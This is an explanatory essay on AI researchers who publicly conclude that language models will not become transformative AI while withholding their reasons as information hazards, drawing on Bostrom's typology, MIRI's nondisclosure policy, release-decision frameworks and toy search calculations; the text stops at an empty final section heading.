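# Disclosing conclusions about AI limitations while withholding the mechanisms behind them

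## Background: language-model limits, brain-like AGI and information hazards

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what their makers intend, believe that LLMs lack something essential and will never, by themselves, become AI that radically changes the world. A few of these researchers say so publicly but withhold their explanation, because a correct account of what is missing might help somebody add it.

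In April 2023 Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* on the forum LessWrong. He called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", someone who expects LLMs to stall before they reach "transformative AI". He declined to defend this view, writing that the topic was outside the scope of the post and also "difficult for me to discuss publicly thanks to infohazard issues". He explained in a footnote that he thought it would be bad for transformative AI to arrive soon, and that his ideas about what powerful AI requires could bring it slightly closer if they were right. At least two commenters took the same position on their own theories.

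### How developers make a language model

An LLM is a neural network, made of many simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers set those weights in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The usual penalty for a guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model",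 which continues a text roughly as the people who wrote its training data would have. Text prediction is a case of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce behaviour it has observed.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model on further examples suited to its intended use. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores may reflect what human judges prefer. For mathematics and code, they can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method matters here because it doesn't require the model to copy anyone. If the model happens to find a solution that no person ever wrote down, training will still reinforce it.

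The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. An argument that a pure text predictor will never be transformative therefore no longer applies to the systems that companies sell. Anyone who says in 2026 that LLMs lack something has to mean LLMs that have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and Byrnes has confirmed that he does mean this.

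### What "transformative" rules in and out

The most cited definition comes from the grant-making world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed version under which any one of these would do:

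- AI that could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

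Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be more inclusive than related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, and a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. Transformative AI can have large gaps in its abilities if its strengths are enough to radically change the economy or the pace of science.

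This makes Byrnes's claim bolder than it may sound. One missing human ability is enough to deny that LLMs will become AGI, but to deny that they will become transformative, the missing ability has to block every route on Karnofsky's list. How bold the claim is depends on the threshold for "transformative", which is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper on the competing definitions, says it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to precipitate change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Byrnes's post defines the term even more loosely, as AI that would "radically change the world". His example is well above Karnofsky's minimum, with brain-like algorithms as insightful as any human, thinking 100 times faster, in perhaps trillions of copies. An AI that took over half the world's paid work but never had an original scientific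 idea would fall between that minimum and Byrnes's example. One commenter under the post held that LLMs would never be generally intelligent but would be "absolutely transformative" anyway.

### Brain-like AGI, and why someone who fears it studies it

Byrnes came to his doubts about LLMs through his work on brain-like AGI, a possible future AI whose learning algorithms resemble those of the human brain. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the brain as running a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines. A model-based learner builds a predictive model of the world and uses it to choose what to do, whereas a simpler learner repeats whatever was rewarded before. On his account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns this model from scratch. Older structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the rewards,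 such as treating pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He traces every human desire, including compassion and justice, back to those rewards. Many scientists disagree, and Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker among the opponents of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

He thinks the danger lies in the reward function, because whoever builds such a system can put any code there. He expects the wrong code to yield an AI callously indifferent to whether people live or die, and nobody knows what the right code is. Decent motives also wouldn't arise on their own. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by model-based reinforcement learning, would produce random outputs forever if a programmer set its reward to zero.

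Byrnes has devoted his career to brain-like AGI, which he regards as a threat to prepare for. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety and doesn't like earthquakes. He guesses that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he is unsure about both ends of that range. To work on making such a system safe, he needs a fairly detailed idea of how it would learn, and to the extent that his idea is correct, it would also help someone trying to build one.

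### Two grounds for doubting LLMs

In 2023, Byrnes divided LLM plateau-ists into two groups, theoretical and empirical. The theoretical group has a view of what transformative AI requires and thinks that LLMs "just aren't built right" for it. The empirical group is not very impressed by what current models can do and thinks the world will run out of data or computing power before better models get far enough.

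The worry about data shows what an empirical case looks like when someone works it out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast that they later revised with figures for 2024, compared the supply of public human-written text with the appetite of LLM training. They put the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. Much of that is junk, so they kept only 10 to 40 per cent of the text that remained after removing duplicates. Developers can, on the other hand, train on the same good text several times over, which they judged to be worth a factor of up to five. The two corrections roughly cancel, and an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens remains. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The number of years $n$ until demand meets supply then follows from

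$$10 \times 2.4^{\,n} = 400, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 40}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2,$$

which lands in 2028. That is also the median of their full model, which allows for uncertainty in each input and gives a range from 2026 to 2032.

Running out of fresh human text would not by itself stop LLMs from improving. Villalobos and colleagues discuss getting around the shortage with model-generated text, transfer learning from fields with plentiful data, and methods that extract more from each token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the largest training runs could use 125 times as much computing power by 2030 without meeting hard limits in chips, energy or data. Funding may become a limit sooner. The computation for a frontier training run already costs about $500 million, the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, and investors could lose patience if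 revenue fails to follow. Experts disagree about where this leads, and one of the scenarios the report considers plausible for 2030 is that progress stalls. The empirical case is therefore open and has to be made again as models improve, as they have greatly since 2023.

None of this needs to be withheld. Villalobos and colleagues describe the limit and the possible remedies in the same abstract, and it is hard to see how that could have given anyone a dangerous capability, since every AI company already knows that it wants more data, more chips and better use of both. Someone who doubts language models on empirical grounds could in principle know a clever trick for learning from less text. They would then have a reason to withhold the trick, but they could still publish the forecast.

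A theoretical doubt is different because a researcher who holds that LLMs are the wrong sort of thing needs some account of what the right sort of thing would do, and that account is a partial specification. It may be very partial, since knowing that a machine must have some property is a long way from knowing how to build it in, but it does narrow the search. The theory may also fault different parts of the system, which would lead developers to work on different things. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that "LLMs will never get there" could mean that the present design will fail however large it grows, that text prediction is the wrong training objective, or that the transformer, the network architecture behind nearly all current LLMs, is the wrong architecture.

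Byrnes has low expectations of LLMs mainly for theoretical reasons. In the same post, he argued that the amount of computation behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would be plenty for transformative AI given better algorithms, and that much less might be enough. He estimated that a human brain performs fewer operations per second than one good graphics chip. If he is right, the hardware already exists and the missing part is ideas, so a leaked insight is more worrying than it would be if transformative AI needed another decade of chip-building.

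Empirical and theoretical doubters also make different predictions, which explains why Byrnes said in June 2026 that he regretted the word "plateau". Empirical doubters expect progress to level off, while theoretical doubters can see LLMs improve every year at many tasks and still maintain that some other, essential ability will never appear.

### Information hazards

"Infohazard", the word Byrnes used, is forum shorthand for "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Publishing Byrnes's theory of LLMs therefore creates no information hazard in Bostrom's sense if the theory is wrong, though it might waste people's time.

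Bostrom classified information hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of these forms bear on AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options, and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. For example, if a country's defence planners talk constantly about viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are the weapon to investigate.

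These examples involve an enemy, which most AI developers are not. Bostrom's category of "development hazard" fits them better. It covers progress in a field that creates new capabilities with bad consequences, even though no one intends harm. He had in mind the physicists who entered their profession for the joy of discovery and found themselves complicit in the bombing of Hiroshima.

Byrnes's unpublished explanation, if true, would be an idea hazard. His published conclusion is harder to classify. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can spur others to replicate it. "LLMs will not get there" is a claim that one popular approach will fail, which gives researchers less information than a demonstration that an approach works. It might still be an attention hazard, by turning researchers towards the alternatives. Announcing that one is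 keeping a secret can also have an effect, as Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

His typology catalogues the ways in which information can do harm, but he explicitly left aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling an explanation an infohazard therefore identifies the kind of risk it would pose, while the size of that risk has to be argued in each case. For a researcher who publishes a conclusion and withholds the mechanism, the argument depends on whether the conclusion alone helps the people the mechanism was withheld from, and whether it is credible without the reasons that would ordinarily support it.

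## What researchers say is missing, and what they decline to say

Between 2023 and 2026, Steven Byrnes declined at least four times to argue his case against LLMs in public. His conclusion barely changed, but he gave different reasons for not defending it, and he disclosed more than his refusals suggest. Others have made similar refusals, some for his reasons and at least one probably to protect a business.

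### 2023 and 2024: the infohazard reason

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes sorted the possible forms of transformative AI into categories, from LLMs to designs that resemble them less and less. He gave his own opinion in a footnote, warning that he wouldn't justify it. He gave "pretty low weight" to the LLM categories. He also doubted the next category, but was nervous about dismissing it because it included possibilities he hadn't thought of. He favoured a system that, like the brain as he describes it, learns with neural networks that engineers wouldn't call "deep". He suspected that he was the only full-time researcher on AI catastrophe who took that option seriously.

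He stopped there on infohazard grounds. He thought the missing part was ideas, not hardware, so he asked AI researchers to keep relevant ideas to themselves too, and asked their managers not to base pay and promotion on open publication. He didn't expect this to gain much time.

Byrnes was less guarded in the comments. When a reader asked whether GPT-4 had surprised him, he replied that his study of the brain had convinced him that reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous capabilities. He said the reinforcement learning that developers used on chatbots at the time didn't count, because it was a finishing step, whereas in the brain it is central. He mentioned flexible hierarchical planning to another reader. This means breaking a large goal into smaller ones and rearranging them as circumstances change. People do this all the time, but nobody had got it to work well in AI. Reinforcement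 learning was "just one of many things" that he thought LLMs lacked, but he didn't list the others.

Developers have since put enormous effort into the deficiency Byrnes did name. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies reportedly used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Byrnes still thinks that LLMs will fall short. Perhaps he had a different sort of reinforcement learning in mind, or perhaps the deficiencies he didn't name matter more. An outsider can't tell which, and so can't judge whether later events support his claim about the one he made public.

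Byrnes strongly believed that LLMs were deficient compared with other possible algorithms. He had only begun to consider the month before whether they might still be powerful enough to overthrow humanity. He thought they wouldn't be, but he wasn't sure enough to discourage anyone from preparing for that possibility.

The subject came up again in 2024, in the comments on Byrnes's response to Dileep George, who works on brain-inspired AI. Byrnes had written it assuming that AGI would not involve LLMs and that human researchers would invent it. One reader could find no argument that could show much larger LLMs would fail. The reader suggested that a model trained with $10^{29}$ operations, thousands of times more than GPT-4, might be clunky but still just good enough to develop a better design within a year or two.

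Byrnes answered that the question of whether LLMs will scale to AGI was like a black hole that sucks in too many conversations. He said he probably wouldn't engage, because it was "generally not a topic I like to talk about for 'infohazard' reasons". The reader then narrowed the request. They accepted that LLMs might fail, doubted only that anyone could know this in advance, and asked for anything they could study that ought to change their mind. This was a cooperative request from a sceptic, but Byrnes couldn't grant it under his policy.

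He said he didn't share the "supremely high confidence and swagger" of well-known LLM critics such as Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Gary Marcus. He would be more likely to say, with a shrug, that he expected LLMs to plateau.

### June 2025: a location for the missing piece

Byrnes disclosed much more in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which explains why he expects "foom", forum slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered. In his view, LLMs lack it, and developers compensate with workarounds that use vast amounts of computing power and engineering labour.

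His evidence that such a core exists comes from the human brain:

- The cortex, which he believes learns from scratch, is a more or less uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers.
- The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
- The same brain design, without modification, went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

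If all this is right, a fairly compact learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, because one already has in humans. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories contradict each other, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models. He tells readers where he thinks the missing piece is and why he thinks it exists, but not what it does.

People also disagree about which part of the brain LLMs fail to replicate. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer, and that LLMs obviously lack an equivalent of the older regions underneath. Another commenter deferred to the researcher Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered much of how the cortex works.

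Byrnes also explained one difference between how LLMs and brains learn. LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, he wrote, which makes them capable quickly but naturally limits them to what humans already know. Brains don't learn by that kind of imitation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and Byrnes is confident that an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never do so. He developed this argument publicly in a March 2026 post.

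Byrnes also put numbers on the consequences. In 2023 he had compared the brain's computing needs to a single graphics chip. He now guessed that developers could train a human-level system on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation that LLM training was using in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on LLMs, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes says that his hardware estimate rests largely on "lots of opinions about exactly what computations the human brain is doing". Readers would need those opinions to check the estimate, but they are also what a developer would most like to have. He linked to some older writing on hardware and did not otherwise defend the estimate.

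In the post, Byrnes responds to the objection that LLMs will reach superintelligence before any rival approach gets going by saying that they will never reach it. He says that more kinds of data won't change this, and neither will reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. He calls this "my belief, which I won't argue for here". It sounds far more certain than the noncommittal position of 2024, though in the next paragraph he says that he could be wrong and that he doesn't want to stop anyone from planning for that possibility.

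In a footnote, Byrnes observes that nuclear chain reactions had to wait until physicists understood the nucleus, and asks whether ignorance of "[????]" might be holding up the next kind of AI in the same way. The question marks could stand for a word he withheld, but they could just as well stand for something he doesn't know, since he says in the same post that nobody understands the cortex.

This time Byrnes didn't say he left out the argument because it was hazardous. But he wrote that the leap to superintelligence would be even sharper "if word gets out about how this kind of AI works", and that he desperately hopes the people trying to find out will keep failing. One critic, after disputing his predictions at length, wrote that perhaps Byrnes would say he couldn't argue for his views because of "infohazard/forkhazard concerns", and added, "In which case, fair enough." Once readers know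 that an author has an infohazard policy, they may use it to explain any gap in his argument, including gaps that have some other cause.

When a reader asked Byrnes to expand on why LLMs would not reach AGI, he gave a new reason for his reluctance to explain. He didn't want to dissuade people who wanted superintelligence as fast as possible from working on the wrong thing. He would also feel bad about dissuading people who were preparing for dangerous LLMs, since he wasn't that confident and very few people do such work. He then relented and linked to a comment containing part of his thinking.

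This reason differs from the infohazard one, although both lead to silence. An infohazard lies in the technical content of an explanation, whereas here the harm would come from persuading people, and would be the same even if the argument contained nothing a developer could use. This reason is also in some tension with publishing the conclusion, because the conclusion alone could dissuade anyone who trusts Byrnes's judgment.

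### June 2026: no full case, and no plan to write one

A year later, in a LessWrong discussion after Byrnes retracted the word "plateau", a reader complained about having to work out each time whether he meant "LLMs" to include models with an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that in 2026 this seemed self-evident to him.

He then said that he had never published a full case against LLMs becoming "a proper superintelligence" and wasn't planning to. He had written about parts of his view in scattered posts and comments. He said he often talks about his opinions without defending them, but tries to make it clear when he is doing that.

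The record mostly supports him. In both the 2023 footnote and the 2025 post, he acknowledges that the claim is undefended where he makes it. But a reader who wants the scattered parts has to find and assemble them, and can't know how much of the whole they make up.

Byrnes didn't mention infohazards in this reply. That concern may still have applied, but the reply also suggests a more ordinary reason, which is that he can do his own research without proving that LLMs will fail. He listed several separate topics: how to align the AI he expects, when it will arrive, which organisation will invent it, how much computation it will need and how suddenly it will appear. A difference between LLMs and that AI may matter for one topic but not for another. For his own research, he needs to know how a brain-like system would behave.

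He was willing to add specific conclusions. He wrote that LLMs will always be worse than people at the kind of research that goes into inventing a new AI paradigm, though he expects them to help the way PyTorch, a standard programming library for machine learning, already does. He thinks they might conceivably take over the world without becoming a proper superintelligence, but he would bet against it.

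### Commenters who stop short

One commenter on the 2023 post agreed that no language model built on the transformer would reach AGI and added, "Like Byrnes I don't feel I want to talk too much about it." The commenter still said that the answer is not too different from what companies already deploy and that it doesn't require a return to old-fashioned symbolic AI or an understanding of consciousness. The commenter also feared that various people already knew most of what was needed.

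Another commenter on the same post, who revealed more, claimed to have predicted in 2015 that neural networks much like those of the time could go all the way with enough computation. The commenter said the main missing ingredient was a way to route information flexibly according to context, which the transformer supplied in 2017. GPT-4 still had a limitation, the commenter wrote, because transformers on graphics chips greatly speed up training, in which a model absorbs past information, but not inference, in which it generates new experience. The commenter thought this was probably the primary difference and that further details were "probably not best discussed in public". If the story about 2015 is accurate, it is a discouraging precedent for keeping such secrets, because someone else published the missing ingredient within about two years.

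A commenter in the June 2026 discussion used nonsense words to withhold the mechanism. They suspected that LLMs with more reinforcement learning would not scale to AGI, and that AGI would need a breakthrough in either "flobination" or "grinkling". These words let the commenter say that there are two candidates and that either might be enough, without revealing what they are.

The commenter explained the joke seriously. They believe that reliably enforcing alignment is impossible in principle, and they compare the arrival of AGI to everyone they know being diagnosed with late-stage cancer. Computer-security specialists usually disclose a flaw so that somebody can fix it, and they look down on "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not to find out how a system works. The commenter accepts that norm for fixable flaws but sees no point in disclosing one that can't be fixed.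 They also distinguish a danger that experts could work out for themselves from one that is common knowledge.

This is a more extreme justification than Byrnes's. He wants to delay brain-like AGI so that he and others have time to make it safe, which means that sharing an idea could someday do more good than harm. That possibility disappears if safety is impossible. The commenter also thought the missing breakthrough could arrive quickly. They saw Anthropic's recent Opus and Fable models as uneven but already superhuman in important respects, and thought a version of Fable without the weak spots would count as a weak superintelligence.

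### Sutskever's refusal

Sutskever is in a very different position because he is trying to build superintelligence. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which has raised $3 billion and plans to do research without releasing commercial products (The Decoder, 2025).

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that the most fundamental problem with current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with nobody scoring each move. He concludes that humans probably just have a better way of learning. Evolution may explain most of the teenager's advantage, since people's ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and Sutskever recalls that as a car-loving five-year-old he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But people also learn mathematics and programming well,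 and evolution had no time to prepare them for either.

Patel asked how developers would have to change their training methods to get the same result. Sutskever said that he had a lot of opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them". He thought it could probably be done, since people already do it. He said one obstacle might be that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, and then said that "circumstances" made the underlying principle hard to discuss in detail.

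Sutskever and Byrnes both cite the human brain as evidence of an undiscovered learning principle, and both decline to say what it might be. Sutskever is more specific about the problems caused by its absence, and he is less sure than Byrnes that what the brain does can be matched with little compute.

Sutskever never says that the circumstances are commercial. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* presumes that he wants to keep an advantage over competitors, and that is probably right. He told Patel that the field now has "more companies than ideas by quite a bit", and that SSI has enough computing power to prove that its approach works. SSI has raised $3 billion and has no product, so its main asset is an unpublished idea. But he put "safe" in the company's name and may also have safety motives, which nothing he said rules out.

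In an earlier interview with Patel, when Sutskever was still at OpenAI, he also hesitated to say exactly what the next paradigm would be. He said only that it would probably combine ideas from the past, and when Patel pressed him, he said it was hard to be specific. He sounded then as if he didn't know. By 2025 he was saying that he had opinions but wouldn't share them.

A company's secrets usually become public eventually. Sutskever thinks showing people a powerful AI communicates far more than an essay about one, and if SSI succeeds, everyone will see that he was on to something. Byrnes hopes nobody will build what he has in mind until there is a good plan for making it safe. He can't arrange a demonstration himself, and he would be most completely vindicated if someone built it, which he is trying to delay.

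### MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy

The idea that alignment researchers should keep their results private predates these statements. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the institute would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

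MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts, such as what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Soares described two forms that success might take. It might be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. The square root of a number between 4 and 9, for example, lies between 2 and 3. This tracks errors but doesn't make the computer faster, so a discovery of this kind would be safe to spread as widely as possible. Or success might be like probability theory, which was central to the invention of machine learning even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A discovery of that kind could help capabilities research in unforeseen ways.

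Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind an insight would be, and concluded that delays might need to be very long. He also noted that the danger shrinks if AGI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how developers build it. The worry is therefore especially strong for someone with Byrnes's views, because Byrnes thinks today's methods are the wrong ones, which leaves time and room for a new idea to matter.

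Fear of helping capabilities research was only part of the motive for secrecy. Soares believed that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain themselves. He also reported that people at MIRI had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. These are researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that secrecy can help people think, apart from any role in keeping ideas from competitors.

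MIRI's policy covers much more than Byrnes's does. He publishes constantly, tells readers what he has concluded and says which part he is leaving out. Under MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default, outsiders may not know that a result exists, so they have no bare conclusion to exploit or doubt. The announcement of the policy did resemble Byrnes's posts, in that Soares warned he was conveying what he believed "but not necessarily why" and wasn't trying to give an argument that would lead any rational person to adopt the same policy.

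Soares acknowledged that MIRI's nondisclosure policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems, which he called "a real cost". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. Soares also said in 2018 that MIRI was not aiming at outreach or persuasion, but by the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute was turning to policy and outreach.

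## How much each level of detail gives away

A researcher can stop at many levels of detail between "LLMs won't get there" and a working design. In 2023 Byrnes put his conclusion in a footnote and named two missing abilities in the comments, and by 2025 he was pointing to the cortex. Whether withholding the rest protects anything depends on how much a developer gains from each level of detail.

### Scales for releasing research

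Partial release became controversial in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not immediately publish the full version of its language model GPT-2, for fear of misuse. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a publicity stunt. A few months later Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, argued that the choice was never simply between releasing and not releasing. Their main concern was software for cloning voices and faking video. They divided the decision into three parts:

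- **Content.** A lab can publish a system that anyone can run, or only its source code, its training data, the trained model or a paper.
- **Timing.** It can publish at once, on a fixed date, after a periodic review of the risk, or when somebody else publishes the same thing.
- **Distribution.** It can publish to everyone, to people who apply for access, or to a trusted group.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that ordinary publication already discloses only part of the work. Few labs always release a system that others can run, and many leave out details others would need to replicate the results easily. Their reasons are often practical or commercial.

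The 2019 menu has one line for ideas, "paper/concept", with a note that the level of detail can vary. That was reasonable for voice cloning, where the idea was already public and the danger came from software that made the idea easy to use. Current proposals also focus more on artefacts, such as code and model weights, than on ideas. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out a "disclosure ladder" that grades artefacts and the audiences who may see them. Its four levels are full public release, public release with dangerous details removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release with an immediate announcement that something exists.

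Navaie wants to separate the evidence for a claim from the capability it might confer. He compares this to a drug company publishing its trial protocols and side-effect data while keeping its synthesis route secret. A theoretical case against LLMs is much harder to divide, because the argument that LLMs lack something is largely a description of that thing. If Byrnes removed the dangerous part, he might be left with only the conclusion.

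Ideas therefore need a scale of their own. The one below is purely an expository device, and none of these researchers uses it.

1. LLMs will not get there.
2. The gap lies in a named area, such as the way the cortex learns.
3. The missing ingredient has a name.
4. An explanation shows what causes the gap.
5. A description shows how to fill it.

Byrnes named an ingredient (level 3) when he mentioned flexible hierarchical planning in 2023. The commenter gave a cause (level 4) by writing that transformers on graphics chips speed up training but not the generation of new experience. Sutskever's remark that models generalise much worse than people describes a symptom, which narrows the search to an area at most. A researcher can move up the scale at any time but can't move back down. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the equivalent for technology an "access ratchet", because people generally can't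 undo an increase in access.

### A search with invented numbers

Suppose that the missing ingredient lies in one of 64 research directions. A developer considers them all equally likely and tries them one at a time. The right one is as likely to come first as last, so the expected number of tries for a list of $n$ directions is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2},$$

which is 32.5 when $n = 64$. A hint that leaves $m$ directions on the list carries $\log_2(64/m)$ bits of information, where one bit means that the hint has halved the list.

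Suppose also that 8 of the 64 directions are ways of extending LLMs, and that the area named at level 2 contains 8 of the other 56. If the researcher is right and the developer believes everything the researcher says, the results are as follows.

| What the researcher discloses | Directions left | Information (bits) | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 0 | 32.5 |
| Level 1: LLMs will not get there | 56 | 0.19 | 28.5 |
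| Level 2: the area | 8 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Level 3: the ingredient | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Levels 4 and 5: the cause, then a remedy | 1 | 6 | 1, at lower cost |

A hint can save at most 31.5 tries. The bare conclusion saves 4, while naming the area saves 28, almost nine-tenths of the maximum. Naming the ingredient gives twice as much information as naming the area but saves only 3.5 more tries. In this example, a researcher who names the area but keeps the ingredient secret has already given away most of what there was to protect.

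Small hints can also add up. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that seem harmless become dangerous in combination. For example, if the 64 directions are arranged in a grid with eight rows and eight columns, one post might give away the row and another the column. Each post alone leaves eight possibilities, but a reader who has seen both knows the answer. They also describe a "slow drip problem", in which research advances so gradually that it is hard to say where it became dangerous. Both problems apply to Byrnes, who has spread parts of his view over years of posts and comments.

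### Readers who already have an opinion

In the example, the developer begins with no preference. A developer who already doubted LLMs would have tried those eight directions last. If the answer is among the other 56, the doubting developer would need 28.5 tries on average with or without the bare conclusion.

Byrnes is most worried about people who have already given up on LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that the path to AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish the results openly. These researchers are looking for something more powerful than LLMs, and he complains that they use public criticism of LLMs to make their own work look safe. They don't need him to tell them that LLMs will fail, but it might help them a great deal if he named a research area or an ingredient.

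The bare conclusion is more informative to someone committed to LLMs. Suppose a developer gives the eight LLM directions a combined 90 per cent chance of success. Learning that all eight fail gives this developer $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.3 bits, which is more than an unbiased developer learns from the name of the area. It also saves eight tries, because this developer would have worked through all the LLM directions first. Byrnes thinks that more than 95 per cent of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he includes nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in that group. But people with such views are the least likely to believe the conclusion on his word alone.

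Disbelief gives a secret only limited protection, because a developer can use a hint without fully believing it. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the researcher knows the right area, and that otherwise the hint is worthless. It still makes sense to try that area first. If the researcher is right, the developer finds the answer in 4.5 tries on average, the same as with full belief. If the answer lies elsewhere, the developer wastes eight tries and then needs another 28.5 on average. Half-belief reduces the benefit the developer expects, and if each try costs millions of dollars, it may stop the developer from trying at all. If tries are cheap, the hint only has to be credible enough to change the order in which the developer searches.

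### When a name is not enough

Building an ingredient may take more work than finding it. Suppose each try takes one unit of work and building the ingredient, once the developer has found it, takes 100. The expected total is 132.5 units. Naming the ingredient reduces this by less than a quarter, to 101. A description that also halved the building work would remove another 50. Flexible hierarchical planning seems to be harder to build than to identify, since AI researchers wanted it long before Byrnes mentioned it and had trouble making it work.

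Byrnes doubts that construction will be the bottleneck for brain-like AGI. He thinks that once researchers understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, they can find the details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. This is one reason he expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take little work. If he is right, explaining the cause of the gap comes close to describing how to fill it, and an explanation without engineering advice would still be dangerous.

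A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of modern LLMs, but that getting them to their present level had still taken many years of research and development. On this view, a secret principle is worth less than its owner thinks, because most of the work comes after discovering it.

There may also be more than one missing ingredient. Another commenter suggested that the brain might rely on something like 20 separate innovations. He thought each should bring some benefit by itself, because evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful. Byrnes replied that a brain-like system would do nothing impressive by the standards of existing AI until it was almost complete.

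Their disagreement affects how much a hint helps a developer. Suppose two ingredients are missing, each on its own list of 64 candidates. If the developer can test them separately, finding both takes 65 tries on average, and naming one reduces this to 33.5. If neither shows any benefit without the other, the developer has to search 4,096 pairs, which takes about 2,048 tries on average, and naming one reduces this to 32.5. Byrnes's picture is closer to the second case, so he has more reason than his critics to withhold even one name.

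### Hints that name nothing

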